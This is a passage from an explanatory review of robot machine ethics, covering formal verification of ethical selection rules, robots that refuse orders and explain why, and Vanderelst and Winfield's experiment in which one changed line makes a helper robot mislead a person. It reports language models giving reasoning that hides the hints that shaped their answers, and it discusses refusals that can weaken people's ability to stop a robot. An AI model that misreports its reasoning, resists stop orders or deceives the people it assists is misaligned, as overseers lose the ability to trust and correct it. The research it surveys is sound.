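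Overly optimistic predictions do the most damage when a robot compares many options. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a planner tends to favour the actions whose results the model overrates. A robot that tries 30 actions in a faulty simulation may therefore select the one with the largest error. So, they argued, a model's average accuracy cannot establish that a robot using it is safe.

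Predicting how people will react to a robot's movements is harder still, and *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) names it as a crucial area for development. Recordings show only how people reacted to what the robot or car actually did. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down. A prediction that reuses her recorded movements will wrongly show her walking on. The Bristol group did not face this difficulty, because they had programmed how H would react to an approaching robot.

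Researchers also have trouble measuring progress, since they have no record of how people would have reacted to an action that was never taken. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a driving model that generates other road users' responses to a car's actions. To test responses to actions the car had not taken, people compared generated videos and judged which looked more plausible. They preferred ReactDrive's, but a plausible reaction may still differ from the one a particular pedestrian would have had.

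## Formal proofs: checking that the robot chooses as specified

In the e-puck trials, the robot saved a single proxy human in every run. But the runs all began from much the same positions, and the robot may fail from others. More runs would help, but they could never cover every situation. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wanted to be certain that the consequence engine picks the most ethical option. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), they used model checking, an automated method that examines every possible run of a program and reports any in which a stated property fails.

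Dennis and colleagues could not apply model checking to the e-puck's own software, because it was written in Python and their model checker, AJPF, works on Java. The Python program also mixed ethics with navigation by using one weighted sum for both the danger to others and the distance to the goal. In addition, a model checker needs a finite number of situations to examine, but a robot in a real arena can stand in infinitely many places. They therefore rewrote the engine as a small separate component and gave it a much simpler world. The prototype took less than a week. Their proofs cover this new program and apply to the e-puck only as far as the two programs behave the same way.

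### The selection rule

The new engine has a list of parties in order of priority, with people first and the robot second, and a number for the severity of each possible outcome. It keeps the actions that are least bad for people. From those, it then keeps the actions that are least bad for the robot.

In symbols, let A be the set of available actions, and let s(p, a) be the total severity for party p of the outcomes that the simulation predicts for action a. The least bad actions for p are

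best(p, A) = {a ∈ A : s(p, a) ≤ s(p, b) for every b ∈ A}

and the engine's output is

best(robot, best(people, A)).

If several actions are left, the controller takes the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the hole example, turning right scores 4 for the person and every other action scores 10, so only turning right passes the first filter. With only one action left, the second filter has nothing to compare, so the robot turns right and bumps into her.

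The second filter adds a tie-break that Winfield's original rule lacked. When the person is walking away from the hole, three actions are equally safe for her. The engine then compares the robot's own scores, which are 0 for turning left or standing still and 10 for going straight on, and rules out going straight on.

If several people are involved, the engine adds up their scores, because Dennis and colleagues wanted the robot to harm as few people as possible. Oddly, with the scores from the hole, the robot would let one person fall in rather than bump into three, because three collisions add up to 12 and one fall to 10.

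### Two people on a grid

The simplified world was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with the hole in the centre. The robot and two people, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The program predicted the outcome of a move by working out which squares the robot's line would cross. If the line crossed the hole, the robot would fall in, and if it crossed a person's square, the two would collide. The program treated anyone standing next to the hole as about to fall.

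Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because in some runs someone does. For example, H2 may be about to step in while the robot is on the far side, and the robot would fall in before reaching her.

They then had the model record when a person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that person. This allowed them to prove a narrower property for each of the two people:

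□((in danger ∧ safe path) → □ ¬fallen)

Here □ means "always" and → means "implies". Whenever a person is in danger and the robot can safely reach her, she never falls in.

This result is better than one might expect because the proof does not cover the dilemma that made the e-puck dither, in which both people are in danger and the robot can reach either. The robot would then have to leave one of them, and the property should fail for that person, but the case never came up. The people had to move before the robot could detect any danger, so the robot chose its first move based only on its goal. It always went to the far corner, the safe square nearest the goal, and whenever both people then headed for the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and H2. Dennis and colleagues called this an artefact of the set-up and noted that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen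 at random among equally good squares.

### Why the model and the laboratory disagree

Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never fell in. H2 fell in with probability 0.71875, which is exactly 23/32, the kind of fraction to expect when coin tosses are the only source of chance. From these figures one can work out how the grid compares with the 33 laboratory runs:

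| | Laboratory | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person stays out of the hole | 58% | 100% |
| Both stay out | 9% | 28% |

The robot does much better on the grid, mainly because it can get anywhere in one step. The e-puck needed several seconds for a rescue, long enough to dither, whereas the grid robot completes every move at once and so cannot change course partway. The people also moved differently, as the proxy humans in the laboratory drove steadily towards the hole, while each person's progress on the grid depended on coin tosses. Most of the harm to H2 on the grid came from the robot's opening move to the corner.

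The proof still holds despite the disagreement, because the narrower property is true of the grid regardless of the results in Bristol. But the disagreement does show that the grid's figures are poor forecasts. Anyone relying on the model alone would have expected the robot to save somebody every time.

### The engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by removing the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions and had the model checker generate the predictions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions. The checker explored all of them.

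They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will leave a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if each of the other actions would put a person in the hole, put the robot in the hole or involve a person in a collision.

The first of these holds because of the scores. A fall counts 10 and a collision 4, so an action that leads to a fall can pass the first filter only if every other action scores at least 10 for people. In this test only a fall can bring the score that high, because each action can cause at most one collision with a person. If an action could cause collisions with three people, it would score 12 and the theorem would fail, but the test could not reveal this.

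### A proved choice and a good one

Both sets of results have the form that Russell and colleagues gave for verification theorems:

| Test | If the environment meets these assumptions | Behaviour meets these requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | The world has 25 squares, the robot can cross it in one step, and people either wait or walk towards the hole | A person in danger whom the robot can safely reach never falls in |
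| Engine alone | The simulation predicts some combination of the four outcomes for each of four actions | The choice follows the stated priorities, given those predictions |

The grid result is about what happens to people, but its assumptions hold only on the grid. The other test assumes so little that it applies to almost any real situation, but its conclusion is only about the engine's choice. Suppose the simulation fails to detect that a woman is heading for the hole and gives her a score of 0 if the robot stands still. The engine may then choose to stand still, and she falls in, even though what Dennis and colleagues proved still holds.

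In slides for a 2015 workshop, Fisher acknowledged that proofs about a robot's decision-making component cover its aims and its reasons for choosing them, but not the results. Russell and colleagues thought this approach could be practical for robots, because designers never fully know the surroundings in which a robot will work and so cannot prove much about them. Such a proof is still useful because, if a robot does harm, engineers who know that its choices follow its priorities can look for the fault in its predictions or in the priorities themselves.

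Dennis and colleagues listed several limits of their approach. The priorities are strict, so the engine cannot let the robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. The engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which is too simple for a home robot that has to balance privacy against the need to report a problem. The engine can be no better than its simulator, and it cannot work out from first principles whether the priorities it is given are right.

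The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move may lead to a position where every remaining option is bad. For example, it allowed the robot to move to the far corner when nobody was in danger, but from there the robot could no longer reach H2.

Looking further ahead could fix that, but no proof can show that the priorities are right. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check a requirement against, and that programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

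### From a model to the robot's own code

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a different kind of ethical component, for machines such as unmanned vehicles. It treats normal operation as ethical and acts only when something unexpected forces the machine to make a new plan. It then compares the available plans using a set of ethical principles, whose order of priority can change with the context. For an earlier version, the Liverpool researchers had proved that the machine never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. The proof doesn't rule out unethical plans that the machine fails to recognize, since it can judge a plan only by the information it has. The 2016 system was also hypothetical, and its program was written in a special-purpose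 language that no robot used.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to make the program that researchers check match the one that runs on a robot. They had concluded from the grid model's odd probabilities that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code mixed into a larger Python program. So they wrote a Python library that keeps the ethical rules separate, and a translator that turns those rules into a form AJPF can check.

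They used two Nao robots again, one of them a proxy human, with Asimov's laws as the code of ethics. The earlier Ethical Layer had combined everything into one score. Bremner and colleagues replaced it with a series of comparisons, because people find a combined score hard to interpret and because arbitrary numbers give a model checker too many cases. To choose between two tasks, the robot asks:

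1. Which leaves the person further from danger?
2. If there is no significant difference, which brings the robot closer to the place it was ordered to go?
3. If there is still none, which leaves the robot further from danger?

Two tasks count as equal on a question if both are good enough, for example if both keep the person more than 1.5 metres from the danger. Walking distance, or how long the robot could wait at the meeting point, breaks any remaining ties. Under these rules, a robot that can save someone only by standing on the dangerous spot will do so, whereas the combined score had rated that rescue no higher than doing nothing.

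With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker took less than a minute to prove each of three properties corresponding to Asimov's laws. With three tasks, there were so many combinations that Bremner and colleagues stopped the run after a week. The checker quickly found that another property, that the robot eventually chooses some task, did not hold. It could assign any results to the comparisons, including circular ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. The robot then has no best task and selects nothing.

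Real distances cannot form a cycle like this, so Bremner and colleagues added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent. The three proofs then took between 64 and 77 hours each on a desktop computer, for a model with about 1.7 million states. The researchers suggested that a monitor on the robot could detect and react to violations of such assumptions, since the proofs would no longer apply.

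The proofs had two gaps. They covered at most three tasks, but when the proxy human was heading for danger, the robot compared five, two from its controller and three possible meeting points. The rules compare tasks in pairs, so the proofs would probably hold for five, but the checker did not establish that. The checker also took the result of each comparison as an input. If a programmer had reversed the test for which task leaves the person further from danger, the robot would have chosen the more dangerous task, and all three proofs would still have succeeded.

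Such mistakes are easy to make. The formula for the First Law reverses its two tasks, so as printed it forbids the robot from choosing a task for being safer for the person. This must be a slip in the text, since the checker would have found counterexamples immediately.

The physical trials tested what the proofs left out. In one rescue, the robot misjudged the walking times and approached the proxy human from the side instead of head-on. It still arrived in time because it revised its plan about once a second. Bremner and colleagues wrote that they believed this was the first formally verified ethical robot, and noted in a footnote that the scenario was a simple laboratory one.

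Few others have followed them. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which deals with ethical decisions based on risk, reviews the machine ethics projects that included a formal evaluation, among them the 2015 consequence engine and the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test. These two methods complement each other, since model checking can show that a machine follows its rule in every case, and ethicists' verdicts are some evidence that the rule is a good one.

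### Proofs written by AI

Verification used to be so laborious that few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

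People can trust those lines without reading them. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The proofs have the same conditional form as those for the robot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The requirements took little effort to obtain because the libraries already had automated tests that feed programs random input, and OpenNET reports that the project converted these tests into formal specifications.

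Specifications for more complicated properties take more human work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, whose correctness the checker can't verify.

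Easier proofs could remove the obstacles that the Liverpool and Bristol researchers faced with ethical robots. They would not need to rewrite the engine in another language, because the new methods work on compiled code. They could also check more than three tasks, because a proof by argument does not list every case. The argument for the 2015 selection rule is short. If some other action were less bad for people, the first filter would have discarded the chosen action. Showing that the robot's software computes this rule takes more work, but AI can now do much of it.

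People still have to write the requirement and the model of the world. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argued that this has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. They write for a company that sells verification, but there is independent evidence that the problem is serious. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises with an existing method that produces verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier had confirmed properties of those programs, such as that they would finish, but nothing general about whether their answers were right.

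Adding a requirement helps only if it is strong enough. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. They also tested their own method, which ties every proof to a separate specification, and between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

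Those tests were possible because each exercise had known right answers. For a robot that may knock people over to protect them, someone must first decide which collisions are justified, and then describe in logic how people move, what hurts them and when they would rather be left alone.

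## Dialogues and studies of people: refusing orders and giving reasons

Someone whose order a robot has just refused wants to hear a reason. A proof about the robot's selection rule may satisfy an engineer, but it does not help that person. Vanderelst and Winfield thought ethical robots should be able to justify their choices. One of the four works they cited in 2016, Briggs and Scheutz's *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (2015), described how the pair's robot at Tufts University turns down some spoken orders and explains why.

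### Five conditions for obeying an order

Earlier robots could already decline an order because they did not know how to carry it out or were unable to. Briggs and Scheutz wanted a robot that could also refuse because the speaker had no authority over it, or because obeying would be wrong. They started from what linguists call felicity conditions, which must hold before a request can succeed. A listener may understand "Could you deliver the package?" perfectly well and still not agree to deliver it. When a person tells a robot to do X, the robot should check five conditions:

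1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X, both now and normally?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate any principle?

The last two are the controversial ones. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2022) defended them with examples of robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger in the street because the stranger told it to. Another rips a board off the neighbour's fence because the builder it works for wants one more plank for a floor.

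In the Tufts program, role and permissibility come together in a single rule. If φ is the goal that the speaker wants the robot to achieve, the rule is

Obliged(φ) ∧ ¬Permitted(not φ) → Goal(φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to refrain. In most logics of obligation these two conditions mean the same thing, but here obligations depend on who is speaking, while permission to refrain depends on ethics. A supervisor's wish obliges the robot unless the goal is reserved for administrators, in which case only an administrator can oblige it. The demonstration had just one ethical principle, that anyone may refrain from a goal that could harm an agent.

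That principle is narrow. If a supervisor told the robot to read a colleague's letters, it would do so unless a programmer had listed this as a kind of harm. The principle also does not distinguish damage to the robot from injury to a person.

### The edge of the table

In the main demonstration, a Nao robot stands on a table. A person with authority over it tells it to sit down and then to stand up. It obeys both times because each order creates an obligation and it has no evidence that either is unsafe.

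The person then tells it to walk forward. The robot has not yet detected the edge, so the rule allows this order too, and the robot adopts the goal of moving one metre. Its walking program first switches on the sonar, which detects no surface ahead. The goal fails, and the robot records that support is missing and that this caused the failure. It replies that it cannot walk forward because there is no support ahead. This refusal comes from a safety check inside the walking program, not from the ethical principle.

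When the person repeats the order, the missing support is already among the robot's stored facts, and this time the ethical rules apply:

1. There is no support ahead and no exception applies, so moving one metre may harm the robot.
2. A goal that may harm any agent is unsafe.
3. Any agent may refrain from an unsafe goal.
4. The robot therefore has permission to refrain, and does not adopt the goal.

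It answers, "But, it is unsafe", without starting the walking program at all.

The person says, "I will catch you." The robot says okay and walks forward when it is next ordered to. Briggs and Scheutz did not spell out the logic of this step, but the promise presumably counts as an exception, so the edge no longer implies harm. The robot then loses its permission to refrain, and the supervisor's order is binding again. The walking program must also account for the exception, or the sonar would stop the robot as it did before.

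The robot trusts the person without checking whether they are close enough to catch it or intend to. *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* (Ackerman, 2015) describes another demonstration, in which someone tells the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows is not solid. The robot again has to rely on what it hears. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) pointed out that researchers have studied people's trust in robots extensively, whereas these dialogues depend on a robot's trust in a person.

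Briggs and Scheutz presented these exchanges as a proof of concept and left systematic evaluation for later. They wrote the explanations by hand, and a function looked up which stored fact had blocked the goal and produced the sentence prepared for that case. The sentences were accurate in the demonstration, but if a programmer had attached the wrong sentence to the safety case, the robot would have refused for one reason and stated another. Scheutz and colleagues later showed four dialogues in which fully autonomous robots refuse orders and briefly explain why.

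The sequence of checks can also affect the reason the robot gives. The program checks whether the robot knows how to do something before it checks whether doing it would be wrong. A robot ordered to do something both wrong and unfamiliar will therefore say only that it does not know how.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied which reason people would rather hear when a robot refuses an order. In their videos, a person orders a Nao to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman called Gabbie. The cup is empty, full of water, or full of hot coffee. Throwing is the hardest action for the robot, and the coffee would do the most harm. Hanson and colleagues concluded from participants' preferences that a robot should consistently give the moral reason, and in some situations add the physical one. A robot that mentions only its weak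 motors may imply that it would have thrown the coffee if it could.

### Whether people heed a refusal

Briggs and Scheutz tested people's reactions to a protesting robot in experiments published in 2014 and later summarised in a review by Briggs and colleagues. As each participant arrived, a Nao robot was finishing a tower of red soda cans. The participant had to tell the robot to knock over several towers of different colours. It knocked over the others without complaint, but protested when the participant chose the red one. If the participant insisted, it protested again and eventually showed signs of distress. It complied after three repeated requests.

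When the robot refused, nearly all the participants who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order, but roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had gone through all its refusals. Briggs and Scheutz found similar effects when the robot had not built the tower itself, when it did not look human, and when it communicated by text.

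These results are good evidence that a robot's refusal can change what people do, but not that the refusal mechanism works, because a hidden experimenter controlled the robots, which made no moral decisions. The protests also did not depend on a good reason, since knocking over empty cans harms nobody.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) studied the wording of refusals. They recruited 60 Americans online and analysed answers from 58. The participants watched videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot responds with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every participant watched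 all four combinations of request and response and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

| Request | Robot's reply | Harshness | Effect on how much people liked the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | Clear drop |
| Wallet | Question | Probably not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | No clear change |

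The evidence for these entries varies greatly in strength. Jackson and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 1 means no evidence either way. The factor was about 89,000 for the claim that rebuking the student over the hint was too harsh, but only 1.4 and 3.0 for the two "about right" entries. So the study supports the advice not to scold people over small matters much more strongly than the advice to match every refusal to the seriousness of the request. Jackson and colleagues recommended that designers choose the gentler wording when in doubt.

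The robot's wording did not affect whether participants thought it should have complied. Whichever reply they heard, they considered looking in the wallet much worse than giving a hint. Jackson and colleagues suspected that the wording had no effect because neither reply implied that the robot might go along with the request. Briggs and colleagues cited other experiments in which a robot responded to an improper request by asking for clarification, which sometimes led people to see the request as more acceptable. Asking for details suggests that the robot is willing to comply once it has them.

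### Different standards for robots and people

A robot that gives reasons must also satisfy listeners who may judge it differently from a person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared people's judgments of robots and humans in online experiments with a total of 316 participants. They read about a runaway train in a mine that would hit a wall and kill the four miners aboard unless it was switched to a side track, where it would kill another miner standing there. In some versions a human repairman had to decide what to do, and in others a repair robot did.

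People expected the robot to divert the train more strongly than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man if it did nothing. They generally thought the man was permitted to divert the train, but still blamed him more for diverting it than for doing nothing. A robot designed to act in ways that people forgive in each other might therefore still be blamed for its actions.

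In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) used the mine scenario again with a larger sample of 1,002 American adults. They asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. Two of the four groups also read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and one of these two groups judged the engineers for their programming instead of judging the robot.

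| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The small difference between the man and the robot in the last column could easily be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Malle and colleagues' finding about blame, because Chen and Xie did not ask about blame. Mentioning engineers had a clearer effect, especially on people's views of what should happen. Support for diverting the train was 13.4 percentage points lower when people judged the engineers than when they judged a robot with no stated makers. Chen and Xie suggested that people may hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to reflect, while someone at the scene has to act under pressure.

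This could be a problem for robots that explain themselves. When a robot says it followed a rule for minimising harm, it reminds listeners that somebody wrote the rule, and they may then judge its choice more strictly. Chen and Xie did not test robots that give reasons, so this is only a possibility. Public opinion is also an unsteady standard for robots. In Chen and Xie's survey, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but should be done anyway.

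### Explaining, persuading and justifying

A robot can report the rule behind a choice, as the robot at the hole could do with its danger scores, without showing that the choice was right. A robot might also give a reason simply to persuade, so that the woman it knocked over stops being angry and trusts it again. The robot on the table only reports its rule. The robot with the soda cans was persuasive without a good reason. GenEth can cite an ethicist's verdict but not defend it.

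Psychologists use "justification" in a more modest sense than philosophers usually do. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, an explanation gives the cause of an action, while a justification also names the norms and values that the action upheld. In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced disapproval of a robot's choice and restored trust in the robot more than explanations did, even when the listener disagreed with the choice. The researchers concluded that people blamed the robot for the particular action but still credited it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

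That is useful for a robot that has to work with people who hold different values, but it also makes regained trust poor evidence that the choice was right. The listeners may still have thought the robot chose wrongly, and a persuasive justification could help a badly designed robot as much as a well-designed one.

A justification should at least describe what actually determined the choice. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) proposed robots that make decisions using principles they can state, and whose explanations follow that decision-making. Briggs and colleagues likewise argued that a robot needs explicit principles, because a system that has only learned from examples of behaviour has no principle to cite. They warned against relying on language models such as GPT-3 to talk for robots, because these models produced fluent text whether or not it was accurate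 or moral.

Later language models are much better at stating relevant principles, but the reasons they give do not always match what produced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. When the hint was presented as an answer the model had gained unauthorised access to, Claude acknowledged using it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models are now well out of date, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

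In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), other Anthropic researchers, including Lindsey and Gurnee, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school, instead of the method it had used.

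An engineer who suspects the robot on the table of giving a false reason can read its rules and stored facts, or delete the fact about the missing support and check whether the rule now accepts the order. With a language model, researchers can change the input and compare answers, as in the experiment with hints, but they have no written rule to compare with the stated reason. Readable rules don't protect against faulty sensors. If the sonar wrongly detects no support, the robot will still give its actual reason for refusing, "there is no support ahead", but that reason will be false. If engineers used a language model to phrase the robot's refusals more naturally, they would again need to check that the words matched the rule.

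### Refusal and control

Ackerman noted that the Tufts robot reverses the order of two of Asimov's laws by disobeying people to protect itself, and he half-jokingly asked whether this sets a dangerous precedent. The answer depends on what happens after the robot refuses. At the table edge, the robot tells the person what it has detected, and the person can respond with information that changes the outcome. The person may not have noticed the edge, in which case blind obedience would have given them less control over the result.

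Briggs and colleagues illustrated this with Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy circles a deposit of selenium indefinitely because the danger there is just enough to balance its order to fetch some. The engineer who gave the order had not said that lives depended on it. In their version, Speedy reports that the vapours may damage it, the engineer explains the emergency, and the robot goes ahead. Someone could also get the robot to go ahead by inventing an emergency.

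Refusing an order can also protect the control that people who are absent have over a robot. If a stranger orders a robot to walk off a cliff, its owner will want it to refuse. The fourth condition serves this purpose, and the Tufts group demonstrated it with a robot that rejects an order because the speaker lacks the authority to give it.

Orders to stop are harder to accommodate because the rule treats them like any other order. Suppose a supervisor tells a robot to stop while it is carrying a patient, and its program includes a rule that stopping halfway may harm the patient. Stopping then counts as unsafe, so the robot may refrain and does not adopt the goal. An administrator could not force it to stop either, because an administrator's role only creates an obligation, and the safety condition still applies. Arkin's governor avoids this problem by letting one operator halt an attack without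 giving a reason. A talking robot could have a similar exemption for stop orders, but it would then sometimes stop when carrying on would have been safer.

Even with that exemption, a robot's protests could weaken control in practice. The robot with the soda cans would have obeyed anyone who kept repeating the order, but many participants gave up before it complied. Someone who has to halt a robot in an emergency might also hesitate if it protests.

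## Misuse experiments: one changed line of code

A robot whose advice people follow can also mislead them. In 2014 the BBC presenter Justin Webb ended a radio interview with Winfield by asking whether anyone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield wrote two years later that the answer was of course yes, but that he had not realised how easy it would be. By then Vanderelst had demonstrated this with two robots by changing one line of code. Vanderelst and Winfield described the experiments in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* in 2016, and presented a revised version with a much gloomier conclusion at a conference in New Orleans in 2018.

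### A helper in a shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which one. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a player with a robot assistant, Walter, that can see through the cups. Walter points to the right cup and stops the player if she is about to choose a wrong one.

For the laboratory version, the experimenters used two Nao robots. One was the proxy human, and the other was the assistant, which ran a version of their Ethical Layer. Two marked places on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. Before each trial, the experimenters told the assistant which button was correct. The proxy human wasn't told, and set off towards whichever button the experimenters had picked for it.

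The assistant had five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button. About once a second, the layer predicted where each action would leave the two robots:

1. It measured the angle between the proxy human's direction of movement and the straight line to each button, and took the button with the smaller angle as the proxy human's goal. If the angles were 10 degrees for the left button and 50 for the right, it predicted left.
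2. It extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both had a program for avoiding obstacles.
3. If the action was to point, it assumed that the proxy human would give up its own goal and go where the assistant pointed.

Inferring a goal from the direction of movement is crude, but it works when there are only two possible destinations and the proxy human walks straight to one of them.

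### One prediction, three scores

The layer used the same scoring formula as in the group's earlier experiments, except that d is now a robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up at the wrong button therefore scores about 0.08, and one that ends up 1.5 metres away scores almost exactly 1.

Every action has two scores, h for the proxy human and r for the assistant. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed turns these into the action's overall value, q:

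- for the ethical robot, q = h;
- for the competitive robot, q = r;
- for the aggressive robot, q = −h.

The layer imposes the action with the highest q, provided that it beats the lowest by more than 0.2.

Suppose the buttons are 1.5 metres apart, the assistant is waiting halfway between them, and the proxy human is walking to the wrong one. If the assistant can reach that button first, the values are:

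| Assistant's action | Where the proxy human ends up | Ethical (h) | Competitive (r) | Aggressive (−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | Half a metre short of it | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

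The ethical robot points to the correct button, which is slightly better for the proxy human than blocking its way. The competitive robot walks to the correct button itself. Walking there scores barely higher than standing still, because the score measures distance from the wrong button and does not include winning, but the layer picks the highest-scoring action however small the margin.

For the aggressive robot, three actions tie at −0.08, including going to the correct button and standing still. The robot never approaches that button, probably because of how the program breaks ties, although Vanderelst and Winfield attributed this to the robot not being motivated by its own gain.

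Vanderelst and Winfield reported the following results:

| Version | Proxy human starts towards the wrong button | Proxy human starts towards the correct button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot points to the correct button, and the proxy human switches to it | Robot does nothing, and the proxy human reaches the correct button |
| Competitive | Robot goes to the correct button, and the proxy human carries on to the wrong one | Robot goes to the correct button and blocks the proxy human |
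| Aggressive | Robot does nothing, and the proxy human reaches the wrong button | Robot points to the wrong button, and the proxy human switches to it |

(Winfield's 2016 post has the competitive robot heading for the wrong button in one of these trials, which contradicts both the published paths and the formula.)

The paper shows three runs for each of the six combinations, or 18 in all. That is too few to estimate how often the robot would misjudge a direction, but it is enough to show that changing one line of the program would make the robot act against the person it had been helping, which is all Vanderelst and Winfield needed.

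### From one robot to all ethical robots

They drew the much broader conclusion that building ethical robots "necessarily facilitates" (2016 abstract) or "inevitably enables" (2018 abstract) building unethical ones. They reasoned that both kinds of robot need the same abilities. To help somebody, a robot must know something about the world, predict what she will do, and have a model of what she wants. Someone who wished to harm her could use all of this. For the same reason, they called the experimental result "hardly surprising" in 2018.

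The experimenters told the robot where the ball was, whereas a real assistant would have to find it. This limits what the experiments show about the robot's competence, but it does little to weaken the argument, because an assistant that found the ball 70% of the time would be worse at both helping and misleading, by about the same amount.

The proxy human's trust matters more. The experimenters had programmed it to go wherever the assistant pointed, and it never learned from losing. A real player would probably stop listening after a few bad tips, and the aggressive robot would then be wrong to predict that she will follow its advice. The ethical robot's prediction would tend to become more accurate, because good advice earns trust. To keep deceiving her, a robot would have to give good advice most of the time and lie only when the bets were large, which would take far more than changing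 one line of code. This difficulty offers less protection where one piece of bad advice is enough to cause harm, as it might be with a dose of medicine. It offers none against the competitive robot, which doesn't need her trust.

The word "facilitates" also raises the question of how much an ethical robot helps somebody who wants an unethical one. A swindler with access to Walter's code would save a lot of work. But most of that work is predicting where people will go, and engineers build such predictors anyway for delivery robots and driverless cars. If nobody had ever built an ethical robot, the swindler could still have taken a predictor from one of those machines and added a harmful score.

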